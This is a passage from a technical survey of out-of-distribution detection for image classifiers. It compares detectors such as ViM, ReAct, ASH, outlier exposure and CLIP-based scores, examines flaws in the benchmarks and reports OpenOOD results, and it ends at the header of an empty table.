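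$$p_{\text{extra}}(x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\lVert\phi^{\perp}(x)\rVert)}{\exp(\alpha\lVert\phi^{\perp}(x)\rVert) + \sum_i\exp f_i(x)}.$$

Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to using the energy score with a penalty for the residual:

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_i\exp f_i(x) - \alpha\lVert\phi^{\perp}(x)\rVert.$$

The energy score alone can't separate two images that both score 10. If their residuals have lengths 4 and 16, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ their ViM scores are 8 and 2, and the extra class gets a probability of 0.03% for the first image and 12% for the second.

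A photograph of an unknown but related object may produce features that stay within the usual directions, in which case the penalty adds little except noise. Yang, Kim and Bahk's figures for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. ViM had a higher AUROC than the energy score on textures (86.3% versus 79.4%) but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (72.0% versus 79.2%).

Their own method, CORE, relies on the direction of a residual instead of its length. It adds the energy score to the remainder score described earlier, which is the cosine between an image's remainder $u(x)$ and the average direction $m_{\hat y}$ for its predicted class $\hat y$:

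$$s_{\text{CORE}}(x) = \frac{s_{\text{energy}}(x)-a_1}{b_1} + \frac{\cos\!\big(u(x), m_{\hat y}\big)-a_2}{b_2},$$

where $a_1, b_1$ and $a_2, b_2$ are the mean and standard deviation of each component on familiar images. The rescaling is necessary because energy scores typically run from 5 to 30 and cosines only from −1 to 1.

CORE had the highest AUROC on two of the three ImageNet networks in the comparison and tied for the highest on the third, a ResNet-50. Using about 13 training images per class instead of all of them lowered its AUROC by at most 0.8 points. On CIFAR-100, a method that adds together Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores from several layers did much better than CORE, with an AUROC of 87.7% against 82.1% on the ResNet-18.

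The measured correlation between the two components was 0.3 to 0.4, which is low enough for the second component to be useful. Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the components fail on different images because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. But perpendicular directions can still vary together across images, so the geometry doesn't guarantee a low correlation.

### Editing the features before scoring

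Activation shaping changes the penultimate features, also called activations, and then computes the logits and energy score as usual. ReAct clips each activation at a fixed ceiling $b$, replacing $\phi_j$ with $\min(\phi_j, b)$. This is meant to limit the few abnormally large activations that unfamiliar images often produce, which inflate a logit. If a fox gives activations of 1, 2 and 9, and all three have a weight of 1 for "dog", a ceiling of 3 lowers the "dog" logit from 12 to 6. A typical dog with activations of 3, 3 and 3 keeps its logit of 9.

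ASH, short for activation shaping, sets an image's smallest activations to zero. One version, ASH-S, also multiplies the remaining activations by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those it kept. For activations of 1, 1, 2 and 6, keeping the top two gives $r = 10/8 = 1.25$, so the 2 and the 6 are multiplied by about 3.5. SCALE, a later variant, multiplies all the activations by this factor without setting any to zero.

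Guglielmo and Masana compared these methods with their own, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), on OpenOOD test sets. The other methods used settings tuned on OOD images. The table gives AUROC for each method.

| Network and training set | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
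| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 84.0 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1K | 59.4 | 80.9 | 26.9 | 65.2 | 84.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 72.4 | 79.1 | 22.7 | 68.6 | 81.5 |

ReAct helps on the ResNet-50 but not on CIFAR-10. This may be because ReAct assumes that the largest activations are higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that this was true on ImageNet, but that the opposite was true on CIFAR-10.

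ASH-S is one of the best methods on the ResNet-50 but worse than chance on the vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some of a transformer's features. Activations in both networks can be negative, and Guglielmo and Masana point out that the ratio $r$ then loses its meaning. For example, activations of −6, −3, 2 and 6 give a ratio of −1/8, so the factor that should enlarge the surviving activations shrinks them.

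However, the pruning itself seems to cause most of the drop. The ratio cannot be the main cause, because a version of ASH that prunes without scaling also fell to 22.3% on the transformer, while SCALE, which uses the ratio but doesn't prune, stayed at 68.6%. In a network with negative activations, setting the lowest values to zero removes large negative numbers that affect the logits as much as large positive ones do.

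RAS replaces activations according to their rank instead of capping or pruning them. It sorts the activations of each familiar image by size, then averages them across images at each rank to get a reference profile. For a new image, it replaces the largest activation with the average largest, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. With a profile of 4, 1 and 0.5, activations of 9, 0.2 and 3 become 4, 0.5 and 1. Every image then has the same set of values, and only their assignment to features differs. The method has nothing to tune, and it changed classification accuracy by no more than about 0.2 points.

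Guglielmo and Masana's claim that RAS beat every other method in all but one of eight settings is correct for FPR95, but another method had a higher AUROC in three of the eight. RAS also helps less on near-OOD images. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, it raised AUROC by 4.8 points on plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist but lowered it by 0.8 on SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet classes chosen for their similarity to the known ones. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 points.

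### Training with outliers

The detectors above take the features as they find them. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, changes them by adding a second collection of images to the training. The network learns the usual labels for familiar images and learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the outliers. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K\log p_i(x')\Big],$$

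where $D_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier collection and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second term. For each outlier, this term is smallest, at $\log K$, when every class has probability $1/K$. If the dog-and-cat network gives an outlier 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", the term is 1.20, compared with a minimum of 0.69. Its derivative with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$, so training lowers the logit of any class with more than its equal share. After training, a simple score such as MSP can serve as the detector.

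The method relies on the unfamiliar images a model meets in use being similar enough to the outliers it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using outliers from 597 ImageNet classes and $\alpha = 0.5$. Compared with ordinary training, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD sets, which included textures, scenes and other photographs. It did not improve detection of handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the natural photographs among the outliers.

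Li, Lu and colleagues saw the same dependence in a related method, which gives the classifier an extra class for everything unknown. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the unknown class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

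Outlier exposure also lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images. On covariate-shifted pictures of the known classes, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, averaged over three training runs. The shifted pictures came from two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute the loss to training that rewards uncertainty over a wide range of images. A blurred picture of a dog may then resemble the outliers enough that the network loses confidence in the right label.

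The choice of outliers may have made the loss larger. The outliers came from ImageNet, as do STL-10 and part of CINIC-10, so the network could have learned to associate the look of ImageNet photographs with uncertainty. That would not explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of altered CIFAR-10 images. The experiment used only one outlier collection, and the size of the effect may differ with others. But it shows that higher detection scores can come with worse classification of blurred and noisy images, which detection benchmarks that report only AUROC would not reveal.

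### Class names as a detector

An image-text model can detect unfamiliar classes without training on the known ones. CLIP, the best-known such model, has one network for images and one for text. Training on captioned images makes the two networks produce similar vectors for an image and a text that describes it. To build a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares a new image's vector $g$ with the text vector $t_c$ of each class. The cosine similarities $\ell_c = \cos(g, t_c)$ replace the logits, and the class with the highest similarity is the predicted label. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled images of the classes.

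"Unfamiliar" means something different for a pretrained model such as CLIP. CLIP was almost certainly trained on pictures of foxes, so a fox is unfamiliar only because "fox" is missing from the list of class names.

The simplest zero-shot detector, MCM (maximum concept matching), applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest probability. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show what this score measures. Similarities usually differ by only a few tenths or less, so a temperature of 1 is already high relative to the gaps between them, and

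$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\Big(\max_c\ell_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c\ell_c\Big).$$

MCM therefore ranks images by how far the best match exceeds the average match, a quantity De la Jara and colleagues call *sharpness*. ODIN's temperature step approaches the same quantity at high $T$, up to a constant factor. The maximum logit instead gives the *level*, or how well the best name matches in absolute terms. An invented example with two names shows the difference.

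| Picture | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" | Level | Sharpness | MCM at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Fox | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.510 |
| Aeroplane | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.520 |

MCM rates the aeroplane as more familiar than the fox, although neither name fits it well. The maximum logit reverses that order.

A method called NegLabel brings in outside knowledge by adding negative labels, about 10,000 words that are not class names. It takes these words from WordNet, a large dictionary database of English. The score is the share of softmax probability that goes to the real class names,

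$$s_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c\in\text{names}}\exp(\ell_c/T)}{\sum_{c\in\text{names}}\exp(\ell_c/T) + \sum_{n\in\text{negatives}}\exp(\ell_n/T)}.$$

If $T = 0.01$ and the only added word is "fox", with a similarity of 0.31 to the fox picture, the class names receive 0.7% of the probability and the detector rejects the picture. If the only added word is instead "teapot", with a similarity of 0.15, the class names receive over 99.9% and the detector accepts the picture. The method uses outlier words in place of outlier images, so it still depends on which outliers the collection contains.

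### Rankings that don't carry over

Most tests of zero-shot detectors use ImageNet-1K as the list of known classes. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, using the same CLIP model and code throughout. The table gives FPR95 for four of the detectors on six of the datasets. The Mahalanobis detector here uses CLIP's image features, with CLIP's predictions as the class labels.

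| Known classes | Maximum logit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| 200 bird species | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| Infographics | 100 | 87 | 81 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 32 | 0 | 70 |

No detector is reliable on every dataset. NegLabel is the best of the four on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100 and digits. The Mahalanobis detector has the lowest average FPR95, 35%, but accepts almost every unfamiliar image when the known classes are those of ImageNet-1K. All seven detectors have an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset.

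De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by how informative level and sharpness are on each dataset. With the 1,000 names of ImageNet-1K, a familiar picture usually has one name that stands out, while an unfamiliar picture matches several about equally well, so sharpness is informative. With 200 bird species, a bird matches many names strongly and other objects match none, so level is informative, but MCM discards it. CLIP learned mainly from ordinary photographs, so satellite images match no name sharply, and MCM does badly even on familiar ones.

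NegLabel depends on whether its words distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Its selection procedure adapts very little to the task, and the words it chose for other datasets overlapped by about 90% with those it chose for ImageNet. A word list that works for everyday photographs may contain many words that fit a handwritten 7 as well as "seven" does, in which case the detector rejects familiar digits.

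The Mahalanobis detector may have failed on ImageNet-1K simply because it was fitted on too few images. In a larger run on the full test sets, De la Jara and colleagues fitted it on only 1,000 images, about one per class, and it had an FPR95 of 97%. The average of a single image is just that image, so fitting the detector on more images might improve it.

Some of the tests also use a shared pool of OOD images without removing pictures that belong to the known classes, so a detector that correctly accepts such a picture is marked wrong. But the reversals don't depend on those tests. On the standard OpenOOD test sets, NegLabel had a lower FPR95 than the maximum logit for ImageNet-1K (46% against 73%) and a higher one for CIFAR-100 (89% against 62%). Changing the image-text model can also change the ranking of detectors. When De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two newer models, the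 best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 dataset groups.

The proposed method converts the original score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among familiar images and uses the lowest of the three. An image at the 60th percentile for MCM and the 2nd for level gets a score of at most 2, so a low percentile on any one measure is enough for rejection. The level and sharpness measures also include the best-matching patches of the image. On five standard tasks with CLIP, the method lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 30 points to 3.

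A noisy measure can also cause a detector to reject good images. When De la Jara and colleagues applied the combined version of MCM to all three image-text models, it did worse than plain MCM in 5 of 15 cases, including both ImageNet tasks with SigLIP2, one of the newer models. They recommend retesting a detector whenever the known classes or the model change. Retesting requires examples of the unfamiliar images the detector will receive, which was also the difficulty with tuning ODIN.

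## How benchmarks are built and how the rankings changed

To build a benchmark for retesting detectors, researchers have to choose the ID and OOD datasets and remove any OOD classes that also occur in the ID set. If a detector has settings, they also have to reserve separate images for choosing those settings.

Researchers can make mistakes or have different preferences at every step of building a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Several of the papers used image datasets with known faults.

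### Artefacts from shrinking pictures

Many later papers reused the TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs that Liang and colleagues had shrunk to test ODIN. A faulty resizing operation had left visible noise in them. Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, measured how much this gives away by using a score that involves no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

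$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \big(x^{(i)} - x^{(j)}\big)^2,$$

and flags an image whose total is far from the training average. They also made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing operation. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The last column is for CSI, their own method, which trains the network to tell rotated copies of a picture apart as well as to name its class.

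| OOD set | Smoothness alone | MSP, ordinary network | MSP, CSI network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty | 95.7 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| LSUN, repaired | 44.1 | 87.5 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet, faulty | 90.5 | 88.3 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet, repaired | 52.8 | 87.4 | 92.4 |

The smoothness score, which uses no information about classes, beat MSP on the faulty files but is close to chance on the repaired ones. MSP lost only one to three points after the repair, but other methods had benefited more from the faults. A detector trained to predict how far a picture is rotated fell from 89.2% to 77.7% on LSUN, and CSI's lead over MSP on the ImageNet pictures shrank from 7.9 points to 5.0. The repaired sets contain different photographs, so some of the drop may come from their content.

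The comparison doesn't include ODIN, so it doesn't show how much of ODIN's original gain depended on the artefacts. ODIN also did well on the cropped patches, which had not been shrunk, but many copies of those patches had the black frame that Techapanurak and colleagues noticed.

Smoothness alone separates house-number images from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 85.9%. The pixels in the two datasets vary by different amounts, and this is not the result of a processing fault. House numbers remain a standard test set, but a high AUROC on them is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes. Smoothness alone reaches only 52.1% on CIFAR-100, so a detector must use something else to reject those images.

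### Known objects among the "unknown" pictures

ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes cover so much of the everyday world that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each commonly used OOD set and counted a picture as ID if it showed an object from any of the classes, even in the background.

| OOD set | Pictures showing a known class |
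|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these overlaps are visible in the class names. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay". Others come from individual images, such as a photograph of the sky with an aeroplane in it.

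For a vision transformer, removing the pictures with known objects lowered MSP's FPR95 by 25.6 points on Species and by 19.6 on Places. The Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 fell further, by 33.2 and 26.3 points, so the contamination had hidden part of its advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that contamination penalises strong systems most because they recognise more of the known objects. In one photograph of an empty desert road, the transformer confidently detects a pole, a known class, and the benchmark counts a false positive. A ResNet-50 misses the pole and produces a low score, which counts as a correct rejection.

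How serious this is depends on what the detector is meant to reject. One of the pictures shows a flying fox, an animal outside the known classes, with oranges behind it. Bitterwolf and colleagues count it as ID because "orange" is a class, but someone who wanted to identify the animal would prefer a rejection. If a detector accepted 95% of the Places pictures with known objects and rejected all the others, its FPR95 would be about 57%. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured 25.3% with a large modern network and the best of 21 detectors. If the sample of 400 is representative, that system rejects more than half of the pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues call ID, so a good network can evidently distinguish much of the "contamination" in Places from ordinary ID data.

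Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaned alternative, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They checked every picture themselves and discarded any in which a known object was even partly visible. Because they chose the classes to be varied and difficult, a score on NINCO doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use.

They added 17 sets of artificial images that any detector ought to reject, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles, which a broken camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis detector accepted all three kinds of rectangle, while MSP rejected them. ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, and an average over natural photographs would not have revealed these failures.

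### A trained class relabelled as unknown

Contamination can also enter through the data used to fit a detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) audits a detector for scanned documents that switches off parts of a transformer and measures how the features change. On one near-OOD test, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

That test used memos as the OOD class, but the classifier had been trained on memos and the detector's reference statistics included them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. Balachandran first kept the same model and replaced memos with advertisements, which were absent from training. AUROC rose to 93.6%. He then retrained the model without memos and tested on memos again.

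| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |

If the memos were merely familiar, a detector would score near 50%, as it would for any two groups of ID images. A score well below 50% suggests that memos also lie closer to the centre of the training data than the average document does. The two standard detectors scored above chance, and their results could have been mistaken for those of an ordinary hard test.

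Balachandran therefore proposes a check for leaked classes that doesn't require retraining the network. A simple classifier given the ID and OOD labels should separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the network has learned to recognise that class. Every ordinary detector should stay below 65%. In trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings.

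The leak came from Balachandran's own earlier audit; the original paper on that family of detectors had correctly kept its OOD class out of training. When he applied the check to 24 standard pairs of datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which he attributes to the difficulty of that pair. Benchmarks that take their OOD images from a separate collection don't seem to have this fault. It is mainly a risk when people build a near-OOD test by setting aside one of their own classes.

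### Tuning images and training outliers

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from each OOD collection they tested it on, and Lee and colleagues did the same with the Mahalanobis detector. Without these images for tuning, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on house numbers was 50 percentage points worse for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

Outlier exposure carries a related risk, because a network can learn to reject the same classes that later appear in the test. Zhang and colleagues report that the first version of OpenOOD had this overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

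OpenOOD v1.5 introduced a new outlier set for the CIFAR benchmarks. The set contains 597 classes, which remain after removing 203 classes related to CIFAR from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in TinyImageNet. The outlier classes no longer overlap with the test classes, but the outliers still resemble TinyImageNet, one of the test sets, because both come from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had a higher AUROC than MSP by 8.0 points on the near-OOD group, which includes TinyImageNet, and by 3.7 points on the far-OOD group.

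### OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the data and the procedure for some 40 methods. Its four standard benchmarks use these collections.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from 20 TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | same as above | same as above |
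| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | same as above | same as above |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that takes less computation. Zhang and colleagues left out the faulty shrunken sets and removed 1,203 TinyImageNet and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. They trained each network three times and averaged the results, except on ImageNet-1K.

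The protocol still has some of the faults described above. The tuning images show different classes from the test images, but they come from collections also used for testing, so a detector can still adapt to the general look of those collections. The near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K combines NINCO with all of SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues had found known objects in 41.6% of the images they checked.

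The table gives AUROC for some of the methods, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The methods in the last three rows require special training. Zhang and colleagues did not run outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K, because outliers that don't overlap with the test classes are hard to find.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
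| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Calibrated temperature | 88.09 | 90.97 | 77.14 | 87.56 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
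| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Generalised ODIN | 89.12 | 95.51 | 70.77 | 85.51 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 74.62 | 91.54 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | – | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. Nearest neighbours is the best post-hoc detector on near-OOD CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on near-OOD ImageNet-1K, and the reverse is true of ASH. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improved on MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD data but by only 2.2 on near-OOD data. Changing the training helped more on near-OOD data. ASH reached 82.16% there when the network was trained with AugMix, which uses mixtures of altered copies of each picture.

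All these figures come from tests where the in-distribution (ID) data were clear pictures of the known classes. When Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted pictures to the ID data, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points.

### ODIN and Generalised ODIN under common rules

ODIN scored below MSP on near-OOD data in all four benchmarks. On far-OOD data it beat MSP by 1.5 to 4.2 points in three of the four, but lost on CIFAR-10. Its best-known result, a gain of almost four points over MSP, had also been on CIFAR-10. The network, the OOD images and the tuning all changed between the two tests, so nobody can tell from these figures which change mattered most. The weak near-OOD result is no surprise, since Liang and colleagues had gained less than a point with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

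The perturbation is a plausible cause of the loss on CIFAR-10. LogitGap stayed level with MSP on CIFAR-10 in the test by Liang, Hou and colleagues, and when LogitGap uses all the logits, it gives nearly the same ranking as ODIN's temperature step. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which follows the OpenOOD procedure, lists only 0.0014 and 0.0028 as candidate step sizes for ODIN. If Zhang and colleagues used the same list, ODIN had to perturb every image, even where leaving the images unperturbed would have worked better.

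Generalised ODIN kept more of its original advantage. It beat MSP on far-OOD data in all four benchmarks, by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.3 on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD data it beat MSP by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 but trailed it by 6.1 on ImageNet-200 and 5.3 on ImageNet-1K. It also lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 74.5%.

The ImageNet-1K result may understate Generalised ODIN's performance. Where no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs instead of training a new one, and features learned with an ordinary last layer may not suit a cosine layer. This can't explain the ImageNet-200 result, because they trained those networks from scratch.

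Hsu and colleagues' claim that a detector can be tuned without OOD images still holds after these tests, but the method no longer appears to improve detection in general. That impression came from eight OOD sets that were all fairly easy.

### The network and its training recipe

A benchmark that uses only one network per ID set can't show whether its ranking of detectors would hold on other networks. Zhang and colleagues also tried two transformers on ImageNet-1K. Both classify about five points more accurately than the ResNet-50, but they had no clear advantage at detection. ASH and ReAct performed much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance performed better.

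Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. They used eight OOD sets in four categories: near-OOD, far-OOD, "extreme" (digits and pictures of clothing) and synthetic images.

They then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%, and the combination of recipe and detector accounted for 21%, far more than the recipe or the detector did on its own. Without the near-OOD category, on which every detector performs poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%. A detector's score on one network therefore does not reliably predict its score on another, even if the networks differ only in how they were trained.

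Better classifiers weren't reliably better detectors either, although Vaze and colleagues had found a close link between accuracy and detection. Among the 56 networks, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks in that range had gone through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, so the trend may reflect that technique more than accuracy itself. Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on blended pictures and make the highest logits of ID and OOD images more similar.

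SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely. ASH, SCALE and ReAct all did best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the methods' developers had designed and tested them on such networks. GRAM came second, with an average rank of 6.5. This 2020 method compares correlations between activations in many layers with their usual values.

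GRAM is among the weakest methods in OpenOOD v1.5, with an AUROC of 61.7% on near-OOD ImageNet-1K. This could differ from Krumpl and colleagues' results partly because they used another implementation, which follows the original code and uses the intermediate layers. A method's low rank in a benchmark may therefore reflect its implementation. Half of Krumpl and colleagues' categories were also extreme or synthetic images, which might favour a method that uses the early layers.

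The same experiment is relevant to the two goals of detection. Krumpl and colleagues split the ID images into those the network labelled correctly and those it got wrong.

| AUROC for separating | MSP | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctly labelled ID from OOD | 90.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| wrongly labelled ID from OOD | 67.7 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| correctly from wrongly labelled ID | 84.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 |

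GRAM treats correctly classified and misclassified ID images alike, as new-class detection requires, so it is useless for finding the classifier's mistakes. MSP is by far the best of the three at finding mistakes, which is also why it often confuses misclassified ID images with OOD ones. This lowers its score on an OOD benchmark, though rejecting a misclassified image would be correct for failure detection.

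In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict which detector will suit a network. They ranked detectors by a measure that also counts classification errors, so their rankings can't be compared directly with rankings by AUROC. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near-OOD data, and scores based on distances in feature space caught up as the data became less similar to the training data. On vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an image's features lies outside the usual directions, as ViM does.

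They related these differences to how tightly the training images of each class cluster in feature space and how well the clusters line up with the classifier's weights. They trained a simple model to propose a shortlist of detectors from eight such measurements, fitting it on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and applying it to another, ResNet-18. The average gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. The method needs no OOD images for the new network. But the evaluation counts only the best detector on the shortlist, and a user would still have to work out which one that is.

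### Where results stand in 2026

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), opened with version 1.5 and covers more than 35 methods and combinations of them. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight newer networks, but did not include ODIN or Generalised ODIN. The table gives the best results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution set.

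| OOD set | Best AUROC | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 98.8 | 5.8 |
| Textures | 94.1 | 21.2 |
| NINCO | 96.7 | 16.9 |
| SSB-hard | 92.7 | 33.1 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2 | 65.0 |

In Rozumnyi and colleagues' results, the average AUROC for NINCO and SSB-hard, the two sets in OpenOOD's near-OOD group, is 94.7%. The best post-hoc detector on a ResNet-50 reached 78.2% in OpenOOD v1.5. The newer figures are somewhat inflated because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, but a gap of 16 points is too large for that to be the main cause. Most of the gap probably comes from the network.

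EVA02-L's training data included far more images than ImageNet-1K, among them labelled images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the SSB-hard classes come. The model had therefore probably been trained on many of the "unknown" classes with their labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an effect on NINCO and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not particularly help with the NINCO classes it contains. Better features in general seem to explain more of the gain than earlier exposure to the classes.

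The Mahalanobis distance has moved back up the rankings as the networks have changed. It was near the bottom on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, at 55.4% on near-OOD data. On the new Fi-ImageNet-1k set, versions of it that first scale the features to equal length had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks.

That set comes from ImageNet itself. A recent relabelling project could not assign 2,597 of the 50,000 validation pictures to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators examine each one using image searches and descriptions written by a language model. They found that 655 pictures show an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, 962 show an object from one of those classes after all, and 980 are too ambiguous to use. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

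Because these pictures went through the same collection process as the known ones, a detector can't rely on differences in source or style. They are also unusually hard, since a human checker had once accepted each as a member of a known class. In 358 of them, the object is a close relative of the class ImageNet had assigned, such as another breed of dog or a neighbouring species. No combination of the eight networks and 21 detectors had an FPR95 below 64%. Image-text models did better only when given a list of names for likely unknown classes, and the best of them still accepted 51% of the pictures as known. With 655 pictures, the margin of error is at most about four percentage points, so the set's small size doesn't explain its difficulty.

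## Why inputs close to the training classes escape detection

In one test in the ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as unknowns. All the pictures came from the same source and had gone through the same processing, so a detector could recognise the unknown ones only by what they showed. The table gives the FPR95 of MSP and then of ODIN for two networks trained on the 80 classes. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%.

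| OOD images | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
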